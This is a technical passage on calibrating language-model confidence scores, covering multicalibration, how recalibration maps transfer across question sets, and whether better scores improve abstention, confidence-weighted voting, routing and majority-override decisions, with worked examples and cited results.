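Separate calibration maps for each task family can give the same question two different probabilities when families overlap. For example, a question about medical regulation belongs to both medicine and law. Multicalibration instead requires one score that is calibrated within every group.

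*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent discrimination. If a lender assigned everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan, the predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration therefore also requires calibration within subgroups that are large enough and that a rule from some chosen class can identify.

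Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure the calibration error in a group g as

K(g) = Σ P(score = v, given g) × (v − accuracy in g at score v)², summed over all score values v.

In the two-family example, the agreement-only map has an error on the traps of

0.75 × (0.78 − 0.10)² + 0.25 × (0.48 − 0.40)² = 0.348.

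The error is 0.022 on the ordinary questions and zero on all questions together. A score is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if, for every group g, K(g) times the group's share of all questions is at most α. The rule therefore allows a larger K(g) in smaller groups.

A simple algorithm can reach this standard by correcting one part of the score at a time:

1. For every group g and score value v, calculate the accuracy u of the answers in g that have that score.
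2. Calculate the value of correcting them, which is their share of all answers times (v − u)².
3. Take the correction with the highest value and change the score of those answers from v to u.
4. Repeat until every group's error is within the tolerance.

Starting from the agreement-only map, there are four possible corrections.

| Answers | Score changes from v to u | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Traps, high agreement | 0.78 → 0.10 | 0.15 × 0.68² = 0.0694 |
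| Ordinary, high agreement | 0.78 → 0.95 | 0.60 × 0.17² = 0.0173 |
| Traps, low agreement | 0.48 → 0.40 | 0.05 × 0.08² = 0.0003 |
| Ordinary, low agreement | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.20 × 0.02² = 0.0001 |

Each correction lowers the Brier score by its value. The first takes it from 0.191 to 0.122, and the second to 0.104. With a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm would then stop. The algorithm also handles the reversed family without fitting a slope, because it corrects each score value separately. After the first step, high-agreement traps already score lower than low-agreement ones.

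If groups overlap, correcting one can disturb another, so the algorithm may have to correct the same group several times. It usually also rounds scores to a fixed grid, which stops the number of distinct values from growing.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They grouped prompts by clustering similar ones or by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The four models they tested are now obsolete, but the comparison of methods is still useful. The table shows average Brier scores on MMLU.

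| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.305 |
| One map for all questions | 0.230 |
| Basic group-by-group correction | 0.252 |
| One added constant per group | 0.224 |
| Group corrections with their own slopes, and safeguards | 0.225 |

The basic algorithm did worse than a single map because it overfitted, correcting chance patterns in small groups. The safeguards were to correct larger ranges of scores at once, ignore very small groups, and stop when the error on separate validation questions no longer fell. With these safeguards, group-specific slopes did about as well as a constant per group, as one would expect if few groups had a reversed signal.

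### Opposite errors within one topic

A single topic can combine questions or answers that need opposite corrections. Fedorova and colleagues found this with Qwen3-8B, which answered each question once after writing out its reasoning. They grouped similar questions into topics by clustering, recalibrated the P(True) scores within each topic, and then looked at computer-security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80%.

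| Computer-security answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other reasoning | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Together | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The score looks calibrated for the topic as a whole, but it is 26 points too high for the first kind of answer and 14 points too low for the second. Judging by the percentages, there were 34 answers of the first kind and 53 of the second. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large in a single comparison, although Fedorova and colleagues chose the example as an illustration.

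They therefore added groups based on the reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before its answer. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, read each trace and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or checked a step independently. Gemma did not see the original question or the correct answer. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions from four datasets, including PopQA, whose factual questions Qwen3-8B answered correctly only 21% of the time.

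| Recalibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One map for all questions | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Trace groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding trace groups to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

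Using even a single map gave most of the improvement. Trace groups then helped more than topic groups on every set except PopQA. On PopQA, the error K(g) in the worst topic was 0.436 with a single map, 0.192 with trace groups, and 0.090 with topic groups. Average error within topics was about as low with both kinds of group as with topic groups alone.

The result did not require a large model to read the traces. Reading them with Qwen3-4B instead of Gemma still improved on topic groups alone in all four sets, though by less. So did replacing the ten questions with simple counts, such as the length of the trace and how often words like "perhaps" appeared in it.

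Adding groups does not always help. Fedorova and colleagues prove that new groups can lower the Brier score only if they reveal errors that the existing groups leave uncorrected, or offer a better correction at some step of the algorithm. Even then, the algorithm may choose the correction that looks best at one step but leads to a worse final score. In their test on detecting unsafe responses, adding the same ten trace questions to the topic groups lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Five more safety questions lowered it to 0.102, but the worst topic's error rose from 0.068 to 0.106.

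The study has only one response per question, so it also cannot show which errors the model would repeat or how well trace groups catch these systematic errors. A model that weighs several answers in one trace may well choose a different one on another attempt, so the trace groups may partly duplicate agreement. If the model goes straight to the same wrong answer every time, its traces may show no doubt.

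### Small, mislabelled and mixed families

Detecting a reversed signal takes many more graded answers than estimating a family's average accuracy. Among 1,000 graded answers in the two-family example, 150 would be high-agreement traps and 50 low-agreement traps. The standard error of the 30-point difference in their accuracy would be

√(0.10 × 0.90/150 + 0.40 × 0.60/50) = 0.07,

so the reversal would be clear. With only 100 graded answers, there would be 15 and 5 such traps and a standard error of 23 points. The reversal could then easily go unnoticed.

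Family labels can also be wrong. The number of options is easy to count, but nothing in a question marks it as a trap. A real system would have to infer that from the question's subject, format or wording, which only partly match what misleads the model. Suppose a classifier assigns 10% of each family's questions to the other family.

| Maps | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Agreement only, ignoring the label | 0.191 |
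| Fitted with true labels, used with the classifier's labels | 0.158 |
| Fitted and used with the classifier's labels | 0.145 |
| Fitted and used with true labels | 0.104 |

In the second row, a high-agreement answer to a trap that the classifier calls ordinary gets a 95% chance of being right, although such answers are right only 10% of the time. If the classifier mislabelled more than 16% of each family, these maps would do worse than ignoring the label. Fitting the maps with the classifier's own labels avoids this because the maps then account for its mistakes. High-agreement answers labelled as traps would then get 36% instead of 10%, since nearly a third of them would really be ordinary.

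Even a perfect family label can't distinguish between questions within the family. Every high-agreement trap gets the same estimated 10% chance of being answered correctly, including the one in ten that the model does answer correctly. Splitting a family can expose such differences, as the computer-security example shows, but each split leaves fewer graded answers per group.

This process has a limit, because giving every question its own group would require near-perfect predictions. In a basic version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, the number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups but with 1/γ⁶, where γ is the smallest group's share of the data. Halving that share would multiply the bound by 64. They go on to improve the bound, and such worst-case bounds usually overstate what is needed in practice, but these bounds show why small groups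 require more labelled examples.

### Families that nobody has graded

A recalibration map fitted on one task family can give worse results on another than no recalibration. Fedorova and colleagues tested all twelve combinations of fitting a map on one of their four question sets and applying it to another. The table shows the Brier scores on MMLU, where the Brier score without recalibration was 0.233.

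| Set used for fitting | Accuracy on that set | Topic groups | Trace groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |

Maps from MMLU-Pro worked almost as well as MMLU's own, but all the maps from PopQA did worse than leaving the score unchanged. Trace groups transferred better than topic groups in every row. Expressions of doubt can mean much the same thing on a new set of questions, but the old topics may not fit it. In 11 of the 12 directions, trace groups alone had a lower Brier score than trace and topic groups together.

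In the table, transfer appears to depend on how similar the model's accuracy is on the two sets. *Shared Doubt* (2026) found the same pattern when moving confidence estimates between languages. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, reports that calibration errors varied mainly by task rather than language. It concludes that a new task needs its own calibration, while a new language on a familiar task needs less calibration.

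When a calibrator is applied to new tasks or questions, its ranking of answers often holds up better than its probabilities. In *TRACE* (2026), a calibrator trained on three tasks still ranked answers usefully on a fourth, but its Brier score was worse when accuracy on that task was very different from accuracy on the other three. The general model that Xiao and colleagues trained on past answers also kept its ability to rank answers on new questions but needed recalibration.

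The results vary, however. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) found fairly stable transfer between TriviaQA and SciQ but weaker transfer to and from PopQA. Ma and colleagues found that a map could transfer from one mathematics set to another but not in the opposite direction. *Confidence over Time* (2026) looked for patterns in how confidence changes during reasoning. Patterns from another task worked clearly worse than patterns from the same task, although those typical of wrong answers transferred better than those typical of right ones.

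If only accuracy differs between two families, Bayes' rule gives a correction that requires no new map:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a right answer in the new family / odds in the old family).

For Qwen3-8B, the overall odds of a right answer are about 0.27 on PopQA and 5.0 on MMLU, a ratio of nearly 19. An answer that scores 50% on PopQA would therefore score about 95% on MMLU. A small graded sample is enough to estimate accuracy on a new task family.

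The formula assumes that right answers have the same distribution of scores in both families, and that wrong answers do too. This assumption fails for a reversed family, where high-agreement answers are less likely to be right. Applied to the ordinary questions' map with the traps' true accuracy of 17.5%, the formula predicts 44% accuracy on high-agreement traps and 4% on low-agreement ones, but the true figures are 10% and 40%. A sample large enough to show a new family's accuracy can therefore still be too small to show whether high agreement makes an answer more or less likely to be right.

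## Do better confidence scores lead to better decisions?

Better confidence scores often don't lead to better decisions. They can help a system decide which questions to leave unanswered, but using them to reweight votes has usually changed accuracy very little. A score improves a decision only if it distinguishes between the options in that decision, which overall ECE and AUROC do not measure.

### What each decision requires

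A system that has sampled several answers can use a confidence score for four decisions.

| Decision | What the score has to predict |
|---|---|
| Give the answer or abstain | whether the answer is right |
| Stop or draw more samples | whether more samples would change the answer |
| Keep the answer or ask another model | whether the other model would do better on this question |
| Keep the majority answer or override it | which of the conflicting answers is right |

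*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* gives an example of a confidence score that helps a model decide when to abstain but not which answer to choose. The model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. The score is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. If half the questions are easy, the score is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.95. Abstaining on the hard questions would raise the model's accuracy on the questions it answers from 50% to 95%. But weighting votes by the score would never change which answer wins, because all answers to the same question have the same score.

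Taubenfeld and colleagues measured how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong answer to the same question, using nine models from 2024 and four sets of questions. They then weighted each vote by its score. The last column shows the relative gain in accuracy over plain voting with ten samples.

| Score | ECE | Right answer scores higher | Gain from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
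| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 0.2% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 0.4% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 1.1% |

The best-calibrated score helped voting least. The gains followed the within-question measure exactly, though with only four scores this is limited evidence.

### Voting can lower accuracy on most questions

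Using plain voting is already a decision, because a system could return a single sample instead. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna compared voting with returning a single sample on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, using 64 samples per question from each of two small models. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and registered them before testing them on the other 151. The table covers all 198 questions.

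| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| 95% interval | 49.5–63.6% | 59.1–71.7% |
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 samples | 36.9% | 31.3% |

On the 151 test questions alone, voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% and 65.6%, well above the registered minimum of 33%.

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average because its gains can be larger than its losses. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question with probability p. If a wrong answer is more probable, p must be below 50%, and a large vote is almost always wrong, so accuracy drops from p to nearly zero, a loss of less than 50 points. If the right answer is the most probable of four, p can be as low as about 25%, so voting can gain almost 75 points. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for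 Llama, while the largest gains were 66 and 70.

The percentages in the first row of the table therefore mostly reflect how often the vote is wrong. Qwen's vote was wrong about 63% of the time, and on most of those questions a single sample would sometimes have been right. Someone who cannot pick out those questions still does better by voting. Llama's result is also less surprising than it looks, since its single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

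### Gates that decide when to vote

If a signal that takes little compute could identify the questions where voting hurts accuracy, a system could avoid voting on them. Bahuguna tested two rules for deciding when to skip the vote, called gates. The agreement gate draws eight samples and returns their most common answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise it votes over 64 samples.

The agreement gate was right 36.8% of the time for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as voting on every question. An oracle that used the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question reached 48.6% and 44.0%. These upper limits are somewhat too high because the oracle picked and scored its options on the same samples. Bahuguna estimates that perfect choices would gain 10 to 12 percentage points over a single sample for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

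The registered test measured what share of the possible improvement over plain voting the gate achieved:

share captured = (gate accuracy − voting accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − voting accuracy).

This test used a simpler oracle that chose only between one sample and 64. The gate captured 0.8% for Qwen (95% interval −89.1% to 68.1%) and −1.6% for Llama (−92.9% to 74.2%). Bahuguna had predicted at most 10% and counted this as confirmed because the rule used only the point estimates. The intervals are too wide to rule out a useful gate. Bahuguna also reports captures of 18.2% and 23.2% when measured against single-sample accuracy, but plain voting achieves nearly all of that gain without a gate.

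The entropy gate draws four samples and returns their most common answer if their average token entropy is low. On the 151 test questions, it captured 0.5% of the possible improvement for Qwen and 0.9% for Llama, but Bahuguna reports no uncertainty intervals. Even these small figures are optimistic because Bahuguna chose the entropy threshold using the same questions.

Agreement did carry some information about Qwen's accuracy.

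| Agreement | Qwen questions | Majority right | Llama questions | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

For Llama, the differences could easily be due to chance, since a rate of 28.6% on 35 questions has a standard error of about 8 points. The reversal mentioned earlier is therefore weak evidence.

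Bahuguna does not explain why the agreement gate failed, but the gate's design partly explains it. When six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will nearly always return the same answer, so the gate's two procedures give almost the same result. The gate does save computation, using about 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama instead of 64. To be more accurate than voting, a gate would have to detect when the majority is wrong, and high agreement does not indicate that.

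### Weighting votes by confidence

Confidence-weighted voting adds up the confidence scores of the samples that give each answer, instead of counting the samples. If m of n samples give a minority answer and the rest all give the majority answer, the minority answer wins only if its average score is more than (n − m)/m times the majority's. Two samples out of eight would need an average score more than three times that of the other six. Weighting can't correct a self-consistent error, because all the samples give the same wrong answer.

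Althoubi tested six signals, and a fitted combination of all six, as vote weights on eight models and five sets of questions. In none of the 280 comparisons did weighting significantly beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five comparisons had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. This shortfall is not further evidence against weighting, because weighted and plain voting rarely differed, which left the tests little data.

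Weighted and plain voting tied in 98.5% of the comparisons. In the rest, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If plain voting was right in the other 43.7%, weighting raised accuracy by about

0.015 × (0.563 − 0.437) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

A test would need about 16,000 questions for a gain that small to exceed two standard errors, and Althoubi's largest set had 500. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from these weights with eight samples, but not a small one.

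*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also reports a small gain from weighting votes by confidence. A model trained to state its confidence answered each trivia question 16 times. Plain voting was right 78.59% of the time, weighted voting 79.05%, and picking the single most confident answer 77.75%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the model had produced one would have scored 87.19%. Taubenfeld and colleagues' 1.1% relative gain from P(True) would be about 0.7 percentage points for a model with 60% accuracy, and their question sets were large enough to detect it.

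Althoubi's combination of six signals did no better than agreement alone on new question sets. Pooled over all five sets, its AUROC was 0.0118 higher, but the combination was fitted on data from one of those sets. On the other four, its AUROC was 0.0003 lower on average, and it did worse for five of the eight models.

Discarding low-confidence samples can change the vote much more than weighting all samples by confidence. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, the method whose confidence score Mallappa later found to depend heavily on length, and tested it with 512 samples per question. Weighting votes by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in all 14 pairings of model and question set. Keeping only the 10% of samples with the highest confidence near the end of their reasoning, then weighting their votes, raised accuracy in 11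 pairings and lowered it in three.

| Model and contest | Plain vote | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The HMMT mathematics contest provided only 30 problems, so the 14-point rise is about four problems. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence on wrong answers. Filtering can therefore amplify a systematic error when the model is most confident in its wrong reasoning.

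*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a larger benefit from weighting itself, an average improvement of 5.4% over plain voting. Its weights depend on how confidence changes during the reasoning. Althoubi's null result should not be extended to filtering or to weights of this kind, because Althoubi tested neither.

### Stopping early and switching models

Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling, because this requires predicting the result of the full vote, not whether it will be right. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the samples agree, which reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 and left the error rate unchanged at 60.3%. The rule would stop early on a question where the model always gives the same wrong answer, but further sampling would not have corrected that error.

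Sending a question to another model requires a different comparison. The change in overall accuracy is

share of questions sent × (second model's accuracy on them − first model's accuracy on them).

Whether to switch to a second model depends on how likely each model is to be right, and even a perfectly calibrated score for the first model gives only that model's chance. If the first model has a 20% chance of being right and the second has only 15%, switching makes a correct answer less likely, even though the first model's confidence is low.

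Ding simulated a cascade that sent low-agreement questions from cheaper models in the GPT-4.1 family to more expensive ones.

| Policy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-4.1 nano | 30% |
| Always GPT-4.1 mini | 40% |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 33% |
| Random routing, at its best | 34% |
| Routing by agreement, at its best | 36% |
| Oracle routing | 44% |

(Ding labels these results as GPQA, but they closely match averages over GPQA and AIME.)

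Routing by agreement beat random routing but did worse than always using the mini model. Agreement identified some of the harder questions, but the cascade sent them to a larger model that was no better at answering them. The result depends on this unusual set of models, and a cascade with a clearly stronger final model might do better. The oracle beat the mini model by only four points, so even perfect routing would have improved results only slightly.

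### Overriding the majority

Choosing a different sampled answer can correct a wrong majority vote only if one of the samples is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang tested three open reasoning models on competition mathematics. The right answer was among the 16 samples for only 43% of the wrong votes (95% interval 32% to 56%). Voting was right 78.4% of the time, and perfect selection from the samples would have raised that to 87.7%.

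They then tried three ways of generating new answers: more reasoning by the same model, programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran, and reasoning by a different model. They made eight attempts with each method and replaced the majority answer with the new one only if a minimum number of those attempts produced it.

A rescue replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression does the opposite. The change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. The table shows results per 100 cases when at least five attempts had to agree. Some entries are calculated from the published override rates and accuracy changes.

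| Source of the new answer | Rescues | Regressions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | about 0.8 | under 0.1 | +0.7 points |
| Executed programs | 2.8 | 0.7 | +2.1 points |
| A more accurate model | 9.0 | 0.4 | +8.6 points |
| A less accurate model | about 1.2 | about 2.4 | −1.2 points |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. In 31% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new attempts repeated the wrong answer. In another 60%, no answer appeared five times or more.

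Programs were more useful, especially when six attempts had to agree. Regressions then fell to zero, while rescues fell only to 2.6 per 100 cases. Running the code seems to matter. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, executing the model's programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but having the model predict their output led to no overrides. The 15 overrides in that test came from only five distinct questions.

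Requiring more agreement did not always make an override more reliable. With a more accurate model as the helper, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven of eight attempts had to agree, but only 54% were rescues when all eight had to. The unanimous overrides came from five questions, so the drop may be due to chance.

The large gain from a more accurate helper disappears when the comparison is with the helper alone. When Qwen3-30B could override an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.6%. But a vote over the same eight Qwen attempts was right 84.0% of the time without the DeepSeek model's 16 samples. Combining Qwen3-30B with gpt-oss-20b scored higher than Qwen alone at some thresholds, but every 95% interval for the difference from Qwen's 16-sample vote included zero. Ma and Zhang conclude that people should consider using the stronger model directly before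 adding overrides to a weaker one.

### Calibration that changes no vote

A better score can be valuable even if the system always keeps its majority answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so the system should give it only if

p > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, this threshold is 75%. The table applies it to 100 questions from the invented mix used earlier, in which 20% are traps.

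| Information used | Answered | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answer everything | 100 | 70.5 | 29.5 | −18 |
| Agreement only | 75 | 58.5 | 16.5 | 9 |
| Family only | 80 | 67 | 13 | 28 |
| Both | 60 | 57 | 3 | 48 |

When the estimate uses agreement alone, every high-agreement answer has an estimated 78% chance of being right, so the system answers the traps too. Adding the family lowers the estimate for high-agreement traps to 10%, and the system abstains on them. The answers stay the same, but the system avoids most of its serious mistakes. Instead of abstaining, it could show the answer with a warning or pass the question to a person.

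The threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate, so good ranking is not enough. When Althoubi fitted a combined score on Gemma models and applied it to Olmo models, it ranked answers nearly as well as a score fitted on Olmo itself (AUROC 0.837 versus 0.870), but its probabilities were much less accurate (ECE 0.343 versus 0.097). A 75% threshold chosen on Gemma could therefore accept far more errors on Olmo than intended, or reject many correct answers.

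There is less direct evidence on abstention than on voting. In the 50-question test of combined scores described earlier, Ding also had a system answer questions in order of confidence, starting with the highest, and averaged the error rate as it answered more. The average was 0.44 for agreement, 0.41 for P(True) and 0.37 for the combined score. It was 0.30 for stated confidence, but only on the 39 questions where the model gave a readable figure. The intervals were wide, so these results do not establish which score is best for abstention.

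### How to test a confidence score

These results suggest a test that measures whether a score improves a decision on questions unlike those used to fit it.

1. **Fix the decision first.** Before seeing the results, choose the threshold, the cost of each kind of error and the default policy. For voting, the default should be a plain vote with the same number of samples. For routing or overriding, it should also include the strongest available model used alone, since this policy matched or beat the more complicated ones in both Ding's and Ma and Zhang's comparisons.

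2. **Report each family as well as the pooled result.** A pooled average can hide opposite effects. In Bahuguna's study, voting lowered Qwen's accuracy on 66.7% of chemistry questions but on only 36.8% of biology questions, though there were just 19 of the latter. For overrides and weighted votes, the report should also say how often right answers score higher than wrong answers to the same question.

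3. **Hold out whole families.** Splitting questions at random puts similar ones in both the fitting and the test data. Althoubi's combined score appeared to improve on agreement until the comparison left out the set used for fitting. If the score is meant for new models, the test should hold out whole model families too.

4. **Include a baseline that knows only the family.** This baseline gives every answer the past accuracy of its family. In the example above, it earns 28 points without looking at the model's confidence, so a new score that earned 28 would have shown only that it can recognize the family. A held-out family has no past accuracy, so the tester can either give both the baseline and the new score the same small graded sample or use the average accuracy of the other families.

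5. **Score the final decision.** For overrides, count rescues, regressions and changes from one wrong answer to another. For abstention, give the share of questions answered, their error rate and the total cost. For early stopping and routing, report the computation used as well. ECE and AUROC can help explain the outcome but cannot replace it.

6. **Treat the question as the unit, and repeat the sampling.** Sixty-four samples of one question are not 64 independent tests, so intervals should come from resampling whole questions. Bahuguna also tested a rule that used a few samples to estimate how many to draw in total. It had first seemed to work with four or eight initial samples. When Bahuguna repeated the analysis with 20 random seeds, the four-sample result held for only eight seeds and the eight-sample result for 14. Bahuguna had required 16 and marked both results as unsupported.
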